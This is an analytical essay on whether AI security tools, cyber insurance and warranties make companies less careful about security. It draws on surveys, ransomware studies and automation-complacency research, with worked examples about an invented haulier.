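Surveys of security staff address effort more directly, but most come from organizations with something to sell. In May 2026, ISC2, which certifies security professionals, surveyed 856 who used AI at work. In its *AI Pulse Survey 2026* (2026), 35% said they now spent less time on hands-on work, 32% said more and 33% saw no change. Greenberg's *ISC2: AI Reshaping Cyber Roles, Increasing Human Oversight* reports that 65% spent more time deciding when to trust or act on the AI's recommendations and 63% spent more time checking its output. These answers suggest that AI has changed the kind of work people do more than the amount. However, they rely on memory, and the sample would not have included people who had lost their jobs to AI.

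AI Spectrum India's *Four in Five IT Security Pros Believe AI May Cost Them* reports that 80% of the 1,200 security professionals surveyed by the research firm CyberEdge thought AI would significantly reduce the number of people needed for their jobs. This is a forecast, not a count of jobs already lost. In research by the training institute SANS, 60% of respondents named lack of time due to workload as their greatest barrier to training, which does not suggest that AI has given security teams spare time.

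Recent cuts to security teams seem to have had little to do with AI. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) surveyed 16,029 people. In the previous year, 36% had seen budget cuts in their security teams, 39% hiring freezes and 24% layoffs. ISC2 attributes these mainly to economic pressure. The timing supports that view, because the share reporting budget cuts rose from 30% in 2023 to 37% in 2024 and then levelled off while AI tools continued to spread.

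Shortages can also lead organizations to adopt AI. In the same survey, 25% said their organizations were turning to AI and automation to make up for missing skills, and 20% said theirs were outsourcing work. A small team with a new tool may therefore have been small before it got the tool. Layoffs were most common at the largest organizations and in technology industries such as cloud services. Those may also be the heaviest users of AI, so comparing industries would not show whether AI led to the layoffs.

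Security budgets show a similar pattern. IANS Research (2025), an advisory firm, and the recruiters Artico Search found that average budget growth had slowed from 8% to 4%, which they blamed on volatile markets, tariffs, inflation and interest rates. Security Boulevard's *Survey Sees Drop in Cybersecurity Spending Growth Rates* reports that the 587 security chiefs surveyed said security's share of IT spending had fallen from 11.9% to 10.9%. But staff numbers grew by 7% on average, faster than budgets, which would be surprising if companies were mainly replacing people with software. Only 11% of the security chiefs said they had enough staff, though both they and Artico, which recruits security executives, may have an interest in reporting shortages.

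The consultancy ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* found a 5% average increase in security budgets. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports on a survey by RH-ISAC, a security group for retail and hospitality companies. Many respondents saw no meaningful effect from AI on total security spending, while others paid for AI by moving money from elsewhere in their budgets.

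That reallocation matters more here than total spending, because moving money from salaries to an AI subscription cuts security effort even if the total stays the same. TechIntelPro's *Exabeam Report* describes a similar shift in a survey by Exabeam, which sells security monitoring software. AI and automation were the most common reason for budget growth, at 44%, and the new money was going to technology rather than headcount. None of these surveys reports what the money would otherwise have paid for, so they cannot show whether the tools replaced useful work.

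### Alerts that nobody was reading

Tools can also take on work that nobody was doing. Prophet Security, which sells an AI product for handling alerts, surveyed 282 security leaders at companies with more than 1,000 employees. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Emerges as the Hope—and Risk—for Overloaded SOCs*, 40% of alerts were never investigated. In Kohgadai's survey, also for a vendor, the figure was 28%. Both vendors benefit if security teams look overwhelmed, so the true share may be lower, but uninvestigated alerts are a well-known problem.

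Suppose a team investigates 600 of the 1,000 alerts it receives, then hands all triage to an AI tool. Human effort on triage falls to zero, but the share of alerts examined rises from 60% to 100%. Whether this makes the company safer depends on how many of the real attacks were among the 600. Say ten alerts were real attacks, and analysts recognized 90% of the real attacks they investigated. If six of the ten were among the 600, analysts caught 5.4 on average, and the tool would have to recognize more than 54% of real attacks to do better. But analysts usually try to pick the most serious alerts. If nine of the ten were among the 600, they caught 8.1 on average, and the tool would have to recognize more than 81%.

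A more cautious team would have the tool read only the 400 neglected alerts and keep reading the other 600 itself. The tool would then add protection without replacing any existing work, as long as the analysts stayed as careful as before. The 55% of Prophet's respondents who already used AI for triage or investigation could have been doing either, or something in between. *It is Not Yet Another Tool (2026)* found that an AI companion at one university security centre saved analysts time in closing tickets, a task they already did.

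Prophet also found that 57% of companies suppress detection rules, which determine when a system raises an alert. Some of this is sensible, since a rule that produces only false alarms wastes time. But companies also suppress rules to keep the workload manageable, which leaves a triage tool with no alerts from those rules to assess. Adding an AI tool helps with this only if the company turns the rules back on, and Prophet's figures do not show how many companies have done so. A company that used its new capacity to extend its defences would restore the useful rules, while one that had relaxed would leave them off. Most companies could check this in their own configuration records, without relying on staff to report how careful they are.

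## Does cyber insurance make firms careless?

Cyber insurance pays part of what a company loses in a cyberattack or computer failure. It should be a good place to look for moral hazard, because the contract states who bears which losses. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) puts global premiums at about $16 billion in 2025. In North America and Europe, 60–70% of companies with revenue above $1 billion buy cover, compared with 10–20% of those with revenue of $10 million to $100 million. The report's publisher, the Geneva Association, has an interest in showing that insurance improves security, because its members are the chief executives of insurance companies.

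### What an insurer pays for and what it asks in return

The insured company pays a yearly premium. If it suffers an attack, it bears the first part of the loss (the deductible), and the insurer pays towards the rest, up to a limit. Many contracts also include coinsurance, which leaves the company with a fixed share of the loss above the deductible. Insurers usually cover the company's own losses, such as interrupted business and data recovery, as well as claims from customers whose data leaked. They typically exclude acts of war, state-sponsored attacks and failures of the power grid, and some exclude damage to reputation.

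Before issuing a policy, the insurer asks the company to complete a security questionnaire and may scan its systems from outside. It can refuse a company that lacks particular controls, such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. After an attack, the insurer pays for forensic investigators, lawyers and public relations advisers, usually from a pre-approved list. These services account for about half of claims costs.

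Suppose Tarn Freight, the invented haulier, has no AI tool and buys a cyber insurance policy. A serious breach still costs $10 million, but $3 million of that is damage to its reputation, which the policy excludes. After a $1 million deductible, the insurer pays $6 million and Tarn pays $4 million. On the Gordon–Loeb curve used earlier, Tarn's best level of effort falls from $532,000 a year to $300,000, and its yearly risk of a breach rises from 6.3% to 10%.

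An insurer that expects Tarn to relax must charge at least $600,000 a year, which brings Tarn's total cost to $1.3 million. If the contract instead requires Tarn to keep spending $532,000 on effort, the premium can fall to about $379,000 and the total to $1.16 million. Tarn therefore gains from a contract that forces it to stay careful, but only if the insurer can check that it complies.

### Less prevention, more repair

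Most economic models of insurance concern care taken before a loss. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*, by Hui, Hui and Yue, also models what a company does afterwards. In the model, the company first decides how much to spend on prevention. If a breach follows, it learns how bad the damage could be and decides how much to spend on limiting it, for instance by hiring investigators or warning customers.

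Insurance reduces prevention in this model because a breach costs the company less. But it increases spending after a breach, because the insurer pays a larger share of the repair bill than of the damage that remains. In the model's numerical example, the insurer pays 72 cents of each dollar spent on repair. It pays the same rate on only a fifth of the remaining damage, which comes to about 14 cents per dollar of that damage. The insured company therefore keeps spending on repair until another dollar prevents only 33 cents of damage, whereas an uninsured company stops when another dollar prevents only a dollar of damage.

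The example is loosely based on the 2013 breach at the American retailer Target. Hui, Hui and Yue acknowledge that they chose its maximum loss of $3 billion arbitrarily. The chance of a breach, the damage per breach and the insurer's payment in the table below are calculated from their assumptions.

| | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on prevention | $17.4 million | $6.5 million |
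| Chance of a breach | 17.5% | 52.4% |
| Expected spending on repair | $8.2 million | $30.5 million |
| Damage remaining after each breach | $10 million | $3.3 million |
| Expected damage | $1.75 million | $1.71 million |
| Expected payment by the insurer | – | $22.2 million |

With insurance, the company in Hui, Hui and Yue's example has three times as many breaches but cleans up after them so thoroughly that expected damage falls slightly. It is also $10.8 million better off. They describe this as a win for the company, its customers and the insurer, but the insurer charges $150,000 for a policy on which it should expect to pay out $22.2 million. The company's gain comes from the insurer's loss. Prevention, repair and damage together cost the two of them $27.4 million without insurance and $38.7 million with it. If the insurer charged enough to cover its claims, the company would be worse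 off on average than without insurance.

They say the example is not meant to be realistic, and the shift from prevention to repair does not depend on the premium. But their case that the shift can be good for everyone needs a better example. They come closer to one in an extension of the model where the insurer observes how much the company spends on prevention and sets a fair premium accordingly. Prevention then fell in only 46% of the cases they computed. They tabulate nine cases in which it rose, but the company was better off insured in only three of them, all with the insurer paying half of the covered costs. When the insurer paid 75% or 90%, the company would have preferred no policy.

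In another extension of the model, companies can prepare for a breach, for example by planning how to keep the business running. Insurers don't reimburse this work, and insured companies do less of it. An insured company might then spend heavily on experts after an attack because it had prepared badly.

### Do insured companies suffer more breaches?

The most direct evidence that insured companies are less secure comes from Oyima-Antseleve (2023). *Ahead of the Breach* covers large listed American companies and uses security ratings from SecurityScorecard, a firm that grades organizations from outside on things like how promptly they patch. In a regression with 547 observations, insured companies were more likely to suffer a breach (coefficient 0.961, standard error 0.474). Their odds were about 2.6 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 6.6, so the true difference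 could be very small or very large.

Oyima-Antseleve had no insurance records, and instead counted a company as insured if its annual report used a cybersecurity term within ten words of "insurance". A company that warned investors its insurance might not cover a cyberattack could count as insured, and companies that worry about attacks probably write more about them. It is also unclear which breaches the regression counts, since the breach records Oyima-Antseleve describes compiling end in 2019 and the security ratings begin in October 2022.

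Oyima-Antseleve looked for lower spending as a sign that insurance leads companies to neglect security, but found no significant link between insurance and the two accounting categories that usually contain IT costs. These categories also include salaries, marketing and laboratory research, so they could easily hide a cut in the security budget. The security rating didn't predict breaches in this sample, although SecurityScorecard says that companies with its worst grade are 13.8 times as likely to be breached as those with its best. Among insured companies, those with worse security ratings held more cash, which is some evidence against carelessness because it suggests that their managers were not relying on the insurer alone.

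Oyima-Antseleve says the correlation does not show that insurance causes breaches, but suggests that insured companies may become complacent. Adverse selection could produce the same correlation without any complacency. Suppose 100 companies each have a 12% chance of a breach this year and another 100 each have a 2% chance. Managers have some idea which group their company is in, so 80 of the riskier companies buy insurance and only 20 of the safer ones do. None of the companies then changes its security. On average, 10 of the 100 insured companies suffer a breach and 4 of the 100 uninsured ones do. The odds of a breach are about 2.7 times as high among the insured, slightly more than Oyima-Antseleve found.

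Insured companies may also be more likely to discover and report breaches. They have to tell the insurer about a breach in order to claim, and investigators paid for by the insurer may find that data was taken in cases where an uninsured company would have reinstalled its servers without investigating.

To separate adverse selection from moral hazard, researchers need to know what each company was like before it bought cover. Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen had this data for contracts sold between 2019 and 2022 by one of the largest American insurance brokers. In a summary included in Pain and Romanosky's report, Ning reports that companies with past incidents or poor external security ratings were more likely to buy insurance. Companies tended to apply after an incident or a fall in their rating. Ning found no evidence that buying insurance then raised a company's risk, whether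 measured by its rating or by later incidents.

This is better evidence than Oyima-Antseleve's, and it suggests that insured companies have more breaches mainly because riskier companies buy insurance. But it doesn't rule out moral hazard. A company that buys a policy just after an attack would probably have become safer anyway by fixing whatever let the attacker in, which could hide some later carelessness. Insurers were also demanding more controls in those years. If those controls lowered risk by about as much as carelessness raised it, Ning would have found no change.

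Changes in the terms of existing policies would make a sharper test. Oyima-Antseleve quotes trade press figures that 74% of organizations faced higher premiums and 43% faced higher deductibles after the surge in ransomware during the pandemic. If moral hazard is strong, a company whose deductible rose should have begun to patch faster than a similar company whose deductible stayed the same. Researchers could observe much of this from outside with the same scans that insurers use.

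### Who pays the ransom?

In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a company's files and demand money for the key. Many also steal data and threaten to publish it. Because some insurers reimburse ransoms, an insured victim may be more willing to pay or less inclined to haggle, which would be moral hazard after the incident.

*Ransomware Economics*, by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, studied attacks from 2019 to the end of 2022 that were reported to the Dutch police or handled by one incident response company. Of 75 insured victims, 33 (44%) paid the ransom, compared with 75 of 307 uninsured victims (24%). Insured victims also paid larger ransoms, with an average of about €708,000, compared with €133,000 for uninsured victims.

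Meurs and colleagues then used a statistical model that treats whether to pay and how much to pay as separate decisions. They controlled for the victim's revenue, the state of its backups, whether the criminals had stolen data, the year, and whether the case came from the police, the response company or both. Among victims who paid, the insured paid about 2.8 times as much as similar uninsured victims. But insurance had no significant effect on whether a victim paid (coefficient −0.23, p = 0.61).

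The adjusted result doesn't contradict the raw rates of 44% and 24%, partly because the estimate is imprecise. For a company with a 24% chance of paying if uninsured, the estimate is compatible with a chance from about 9% to 38% if insured.

A more important reason is that Meurs and colleagues held constant whether victims used a response company. The odds of paying were about 10 times as high with a response company involved when the police also had the case, and about 24 times as high when they did not. But insurers often supply such companies to their customers. Suppose 60 of 100 insured victims and 20 of 100 uninsured victims hire a response company, and half of the victims who hire one pay the ransom, compared with a fifth of the others. Then 38 insured victims pay and 26 uninsured ones do. A regression that holds hiring constant would still show no effect of insurance, because insured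 and uninsured victims pay at the same rate within each group. Insurance caused the 12 extra payments if insurers brought in the response companies and those companies made it easier to pay, but it caused none of them if large companies are just more likely both to buy insurance and to hire response companies.

The same problem applies to backups. Only 11% of victims with fully recoverable backups paid, compared with 27% of those with no backups and 58% of those whose backups turned out to be useless. If insured companies neglect their preparations, as Hui, Hui and Yue's model predicts, insurance would increase payments by leaving more companies without working backups. A regression that holds backups constant would leave out this effect too. The Dutch data therefore can't establish whether insurance makes payment more common. They show only that insured victims did not pay noticeably more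 often than uninsured victims in the same position after the attack.

The larger ransoms are harder to explain away, but careless bargaining by insured victims isn't the only possible cause. Criminals look for insurance documents after breaking in, and may demand more when they find them. Companies that depend heavily on their computers may be more likely to buy insurance and also willing to pay more to get their files back. Meurs and colleagues suggest moral hazard as a possible reason, but point out that it should also have made insured victims pay more often.

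Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025), in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, examined ransom negotiations stage by stage. Insurance predicted smaller discounts, but not whether victims negotiated, whether criminals offered a discount, or whether victims paid. The 481 incidents come from the same Dutch records as the earlier work, so these results do not independently confirm it. The study also includes 237 negotiation transcripts from around the world, but its comparison of insured and uninsured victims excludes them.

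Meurs and colleagues do offer a good explanation of why insurance might not change the decision to pay. Many policies cover both the ransom and income lost while systems are down. Suppose criminals demand $600,000 from Tarn, and rebuilding its systems without the decryption key would cost $500,000 in lost business. Without insurance, Tarn refuses to pay. If the insurer covers 80% of either cost, paying would cost Tarn $120,000 and rebuilding would cost $100,000, so it still refuses. If the insurer covers 80% of the ransom but none of the lost business, paying would cost $120,000 and rebuilding would cost $500,000, so Tarn pays. They therefore suggest that insurers set higher limits for lost business than for ransoms, or make victims bear a share of any ransom.

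*How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* (Cartwright, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 65 insurance and security professionals, whose opinions were divided on whether insured victims are more or less likely to pay. In the paper's model, either can be true, depending on how badly the attack has disrupted the business and whether the criminals have taken sensitive data. An average effect near zero, as in the Dutch data, could therefore hide some attacks in which insurance leads victims to pay and others in which it helps them refuse.

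### Controls that insurers demand

Insurers can also make companies more careful. Allianz refused to cover a financial company because its devices and network were poorly protected, and turned down an airport that lacked multifactor authentication for remote access. Both examples come from Allianz's own staff, writing in Pain and Romanosky's report, but they are believable because an insurer loses money on badly protected customers.

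Surveys suggest that such demands change what many companies buy. Delinea, which sells security software, found that 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved their cover. In a survey by Sophos, another security company, 76% said they had invested more in their defences to apply for insurance. Both companies benefit if customers believe insurance requires new products, and some respondents would have bought them anyway.

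Even if the figures are accurate, a company can install software that monitors its laptops, report this on the insurer's form, and leave the alerts unread. The software may still make the company safer, since Gandal and colleagues' results from Israel suggest that basic precautions of the kind insurers ask for do prevent incidents.

Insurers also warn customers about new dangers. The insurer Coalition runs decoy computers to attract criminals and learn their methods, and it alerts customers when criminals begin to exploit a new flaw. It reports that 45% of its ransomware claims in 2024 began with a virtual private network (the software employees use to connect from outside) and 18% with remote desktop software. An insurer can often check both over the internet. In March 2024, insurers warned customers about a dangerous flaw in Citrix software and told them how to patch it. An uninsured company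 might have learned of the flaw later or not at all. But in a survey by the insurer QBE, nearly a third of respondents did not know whether their policy came with free services of this kind.

The incentive to be careful also depends on whether insurers can tell careful customers from careless ones, and they seem to do this rather badly. Ning found that a company's answers to a questionnaire predicted whether it got cover, while its external security rating did not, even though such ratings help predict incidents. The ratings also had no meaningful effect on premiums. Insurers mainly limited how much they would pay out, especially to large companies, instead of charging risky customers more. Pain and Romanosky add that a $10,000 discount is unlikely to persuade anyone to spend $100,000 on security.

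Some customers withhold information from insurers because they fear it will raise their premium, and some resist continuous monitoring. If an insurer checks a company's security only at renewal, the company has good reason to improve it before each yearly check but much less reason to maintain it afterward.

On balance, the evidence does not show that cyber insurance makes companies careless about preventing attacks. The best study of the question found no increase in risk. The evidence also does not establish that insurance generally makes companies more careful, since most of the support for that claim comes from people who sell insurance or security products. The larger ransoms in the Netherlands are the strongest sign of a harmful change in behaviour, and they concern what happens after an attack.

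### What carries over to AI tools

An insurer pays for its customers' losses, so it has a reason to inspect their security. The seller of an AI security tool offers to reduce losses but usually doesn't pay for the damage if an attack succeeds. The seller may receive detailed data from the customer's network every minute, far more than an insurer learns from a questionnaire, but it has little financial reason to object when the customer stops patching servers or lays off two analysts. It may even have promised that the tool would let the customer save money this way.

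A company that buys an AI security tool still bears its own losses, so it has less reason to relax than an insured company does. But nobody outside the company checks whether it has relaxed. Insurers' requirements may have helped produce Ning's finding that insurance did not raise risk, so the finding can't simply be extended to AI tools.

The shift from prevention to repair may apply more directly to AI tools. A tool that investigates an intrusion in a minute makes responding to attacks cheaper, much as an insurer does by paying for the responders. A company with such a tool might sensibly spend less on keeping intruders out, as long as the tool can undo the harm. The tool can restore a disabled account, but it can't recover customer data that criminals have already copied.

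Some vendors promise to pay if their product fails. Pain and Romanosky point out that these warranties cover the failure of one product, whereas an insurer has an interest in reducing the customer's whole loss, including harm to third parties. A warranty therefore gives the vendor a reason to care about attacks that get past its tool, but not about a fraudulent invoice that the tool wasn't designed to catch.

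Suppose Tarn's AI tool stops 75% of attacks and the vendor promises $1 million towards the cost of any serious breach. Tarn now bears $9 million per breach instead of $10 million. Its best level of effort falls from $216,000 to $200,000, and its yearly risk rises from 3.2% to 3.3%. This moral hazard is very small because the promised payment is small compared with the loss.

The warranty could do much more damage by changing what Tarn believes about the tool. If the finance director wrongly concludes that the tool must stop 95% of attacks because nobody would otherwise offer a million dollars, Tarn's effort falls to about $34,000 and its risk rises to 7.5%, higher than before it had the tool. The warranty is poor evidence of quality because a vendor with a mediocre product could also afford to offer it. With Tarn's effort at $200,000, the warranty costs the vendor about $33,000 a year on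 average. It would cost about $67,000 for a tool that stops only half of attacks, and the vendor could recover that by raising the price.

A vendor can limit its losses on a warranty by paying only if the customer has kept the tool updated and installed it on every machine. Such conditions resemble the controls that insurers demand, and could make Tarn more careful about the tool. But Tarn could also receive no payment after a breach because it missed one laptop, so managers should read the conditions before they let a warranty reassure them.

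Some insurers now combine cover with security services, often by owning or working with security companies that monitor and protect customers' devices. This arrangement is more promising than a warranty because an insurer that also supplies the tool has a stake in how well the tool works and in whether the customer keeps up its other precautions. However, customers may suspect that the insurer is selling them products they don't need, which will sometimes be true.

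Insurers have begun to write AI into their policies, mostly as a source of loss. Some now cover a company's losses when attackers corrupt its AI training data or someone sues it over copyright. Offering lower premiums to companies that use AI as a defence is harder. In the late nineteenth century, insurers needed years of claims to learn that sprinklers reduced fire losses and to offer discounts for them. Cyberattacks change much faster than fires do, so by the time insurers have enough claims to judge an AI tool, the results may be out of date.

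An insurer that asks only whether a company has an AI triage tool would reward the purchase without learning how carefully the company oversees the tool. It would do better to ask who checks the alerts that the tool closes, how many real attacks those checks have caught, and whether the company has cut its security staff since the tool arrived. Companies might not answer honestly, but the insurer could check much of what they said against staffing records and the tool's logs.

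## What happens to attention when a machine is usually right?

An insurer or a manager can require someone to check the alerts an AI tool closes, but that person may still miss the tool's mistakes. Psychologists studied automation complacency in cockpits and control rooms long before anyone used AI to sort security alerts.

### The work that automation leaves to people

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that engineers automate the tasks in an industrial plant that they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators. This usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary running because something has already gone wrong, but operators who seldom control the plant lose that skill. A practised operator can move the output smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots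 and then can't tell whether the odd readings come from the fault or from the correction.

Operators also lose track of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its current state. Someone who takes over because an alarm has sounded must act before they have that understanding.

Watching a machine is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing changed. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log is a weak safeguard, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The analysts at Tarn Freight, the invented haulier, do much the same when they approve each of the AI tool's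 closures in ten seconds.

Bainbridge points out that a company installs a machine because it makes better decisions than people, then asks a person to confirm that its decisions are right. If the machine processes more information than a person can, and faster, even an attentive person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. This is less of a problem for alert triage, which companies often automate to save labour. An analyst with enough time could investigate a closed alert properly, but no analyst has time to do that for 600 alerts a week.

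Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were working well because former manual operators supervised them, and that later generations of operators would lack their skills. The most successful automated systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice.

### An experiment in a simulated cockpit

Bainbridge's paper argued from earlier studies and industrial experience. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people stop catching a reliable machine's failures. In two experiments, a total of 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered to keep a target centred and managed the fuel supply while an automated system monitored the aircraft's other systems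 for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to step in when it missed one.

For some participants, the automation caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the groups' performance had diverged. Participants whose automation stayed constant detected about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose automation switched levels detected about four fifths.

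The variable automation was about as reliable on average as the two steady versions taken together, so better automation alone does not explain the difference between the groups. People using the steady versions seem to have become used to looking elsewhere, while the changes in reliability kept reminding the others that the automation could fail.

When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation was reliable or not. They could evidently monitor well for half an hour, and did it badly only when steering and managing fuel competed for their attention. In the older vigilance experiments, by contrast, people had nothing else to do and very little happened.

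An automated system that misses one malfunction in eight is also far less reliable than most machines people trust at work. A good triage tool might wrongly close one alert in a thousand, so an analyst could go weeks without seeing a mistake. The 1993 experiments cannot show how people behave after weeks without a failure, though an analyst seems unlikely to check the tool's work more often.

### Missed events and wrong instructions

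Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both forms of automation bias: errors of omission, in which people miss something that an automated aid did not flag, and errors of commission, in which they follow the aid when it is wrong. Students flew a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that alerted them to important events and some without. The researchers told the students the gauges were always right and the computer was very reliable but not perfect.

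When the computer did not flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in about 65% of cases, even though the gauges in front of them showed it was wrong.

The 59% figure covers only events that the computer missed, so it doesn't mean that the students would have been safer without the computer. Suppose people act on everything an aid reports and catch 59% of what it misses. They will respond to more events than unaided people, who catch 97%, as long as the aid misses fewer than about 7% of events. With an aid that misses 5%, they would respond to about 98%. If they stayed as alert as the unaided students, they would respond to almost 99.9%, so relaxing would remove most of the aid's benefit.

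### Why expertise does not remove the problem

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed such experiments and explained complacency as a way of dividing attention. A person with several tasks has limited attention and gives less of it to the task that a machine is handling well. The habit then reinforces itself. Someone who checks less often finds fewer mistakes, partly because they are not looking, and concludes that checking was hardly necessary.

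The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either. Practice with a machine that is nearly always right mostly teaches people to expect it to be right. Expertise helps people recognize a mistake once they look at it, but it doesn't give them more attention, and experts often have more competing work than beginners.

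People can look at the evidence and still miss an error. In some of Manzey's experiments, people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the displays that contradicted it but had apparently not taken in what the readings meant. A record of which displays they opened would have shown that they checked everything they needed to.

### How often should someone check a reliable machine?

If attention is limited, giving less of it to a reliable machine might be right. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often the operator should have checked. Someone who divides their attention as well as possible will still miss some failures, because they cannot look at everything at once. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, they object that the term serves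 to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when poor design may be responsible.

Tarn can estimate roughly when closed alerts are worth reviewing. Suppose a review takes $2 of an analyst's time, a wrongly closed alert costs the company $10,000 on average, and a careful review catches 80% of such mistakes. Reviews are then worth their cost if the tool wrongly closes more than one alert in 4,000. If it wrongly closes one in 1,000, each review is worth $8, and an analyst who skims is letting the company down. If it wrongly closes one in 10,000, each review is worth 80 cents, and the analyst should be doing something else. Because skimming looks the same in both cases, Tarn needs to know the tool's error rate to judge whether it is a problem.

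This calculation leaves out how checking helps Tarn estimate the error rate. An analyst who has stopped reading closures can't know which of the two cases applies. Moray and Inagaki's argument is therefore a better justification for reviewing fewer closures than for pretending to review all of them.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best pattern of looking for a flight simulation in which one task is automated. In the model, this pattern does not depend on how reliable the automation is. By that standard, people in earlier experiments who had steady, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse.

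Manzey and his colleagues dealt with the missing standard by designing tasks in which a known set of readings is enough to verify each of the machine's diagnoses. Participants often checked fewer readings than that. This comparison is a clearer test than counting missed failures, but full verification is not necessarily the best policy, because a sensible person might skip some readings if each takes time and the machine is rarely wrong.

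### Can complacency explain an accident?

A more basic objection is that the concept of complacency explains nothing. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used complacency as their main example of an everyday idea presented as science. They argued that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts, that no evidence could refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. Accident investigators can easily reason in a circle, inferring that a pilot was complacent from a missed warning and then using complacency to explain why the pilot missed it.

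Aerossurance describes a case where the label "complacency" seems to have been used too broadly. British rail investigators reviewed accidents and near misses among track workers dating back to 2005 and listed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of them. In one near miss, a team walked back along a line that was still open to trains because they had done so safely earlier that day. They had misjudged a risk, not become less attentive because of a machine. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety specialist whose work Aerossurance summarizes, recommends describing such behaviour in terms of how people perceive and tolerate risk.

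Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered this kind of criticism in 2008 by defending the related concepts of trust, mental workload and situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you). They argued that researchers should ask whether they can measure a concept and use it to make predictions, because a concept is not a statement of fact and can't be true or false.

The concept of complacency meets that test fairly well in the laboratory. Parasuraman and colleagues varied the automation and the workload, and the number of failures people missed changed with both. That answers the charge of circularity for experiments, but it doesn't help an investigator who knows only that somebody missed something. After a breach at Tarn, calling the analyst complacent adds nothing to saying that the analyst approved a bad closure, unless someone also finds out how carefully the team checks other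 closures and what else it had to do that night.

Twenty years after their first objection, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) broadened it in *The ironies of human factors*, which traces the field's difficulties to the habit of treating people as parts of a machine. A company makes this mistake if it counts a human reviewer as a second filter with a fixed error rate. Suppose an AI tool misses 5% of attacks and an analyst working alone misses 10%. Multiplying the two gives a combined miss rate of 0.5%, which is far too optimistic if the analyst pays less attention because the tool is good. If the analyst catches only a third of what the tool misses, as people did with steady automation in the 1993 experiment, the combined rate is about 3.3%, which is still better than either alone.

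### More automation and harder failures

How much people relax may also depend on how much the machine does. Researchers call automation "higher" if it covers more of the steps of collecting information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out, or has more authority within one step. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Higher automation was associated with better performance while the machine worked (a rank correlation of about 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (about −0.34). The researchers named this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Only about half the experiments measured performance after the machine failed.

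The harm was most likely when the machine went from analysing information to selecting an action. A security team would make a similar change if it went from using a tool that collects evidence about a strange login to using one that recommends closing the alert.

Most of these experiments took place in laboratories, so in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested the lumberjack effect with professional operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator. The operators carried out procedures with a computerized support system at varying degrees of automation. Higher automation did not make them significantly worse at handling a fault, and on one measure it improved their awareness of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect is of little use to people who design complex systems.

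Four researchers, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis, disagreed. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues point out that the failure in the simulator was a valve that would not close, while the system that helped the operators kept working. They also note that each condition had only eight crews, and that the operators' own ratings suggested that higher automation left them less involved.

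The objection about the valve is convincing. An analyst whose AI tool is working well during an attack should cope better than one without it, and the lumberjack effect concerns attacks that the tool misses. But the objection only removes a piece of evidence against the effect, without adding any for it. Wickens and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the effect holds in real workplaces.

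### Rare targets are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without a machine to rely on. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 by asking people to search cluttered pictures for a particular kind of object. People missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. People who rarely find anything give up each search sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting a find.

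Fleck and Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing the "no" key and pressed it too quickly. When the researchers let people correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. In later experiments with harder pictures, the effect persisted even when people could correct themselves. The effect also occurs among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added test mammograms to radiologists' ordinary work, where cancer is rare, and they missed 30% of the cancers. In a test session where half the cases showed cancer, the radiologists missed 12%.

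Some of this is reasonable, for much the same reason that people should check a reliable machine less often. To keep total costs down, a person should treat an item as a threat when

strength of evidence > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the share of items that are threats, and the strength of evidence is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the item were a threat than if it were harmless. If p falls from 10% to 1%, the first term rises from 9 to 99, so people should demand eleven times as much evidence. But if a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is still only about 0.1, and they should investigate items that are probably harmless. Giving up the search early is harder to defend when a miss is that expensive.

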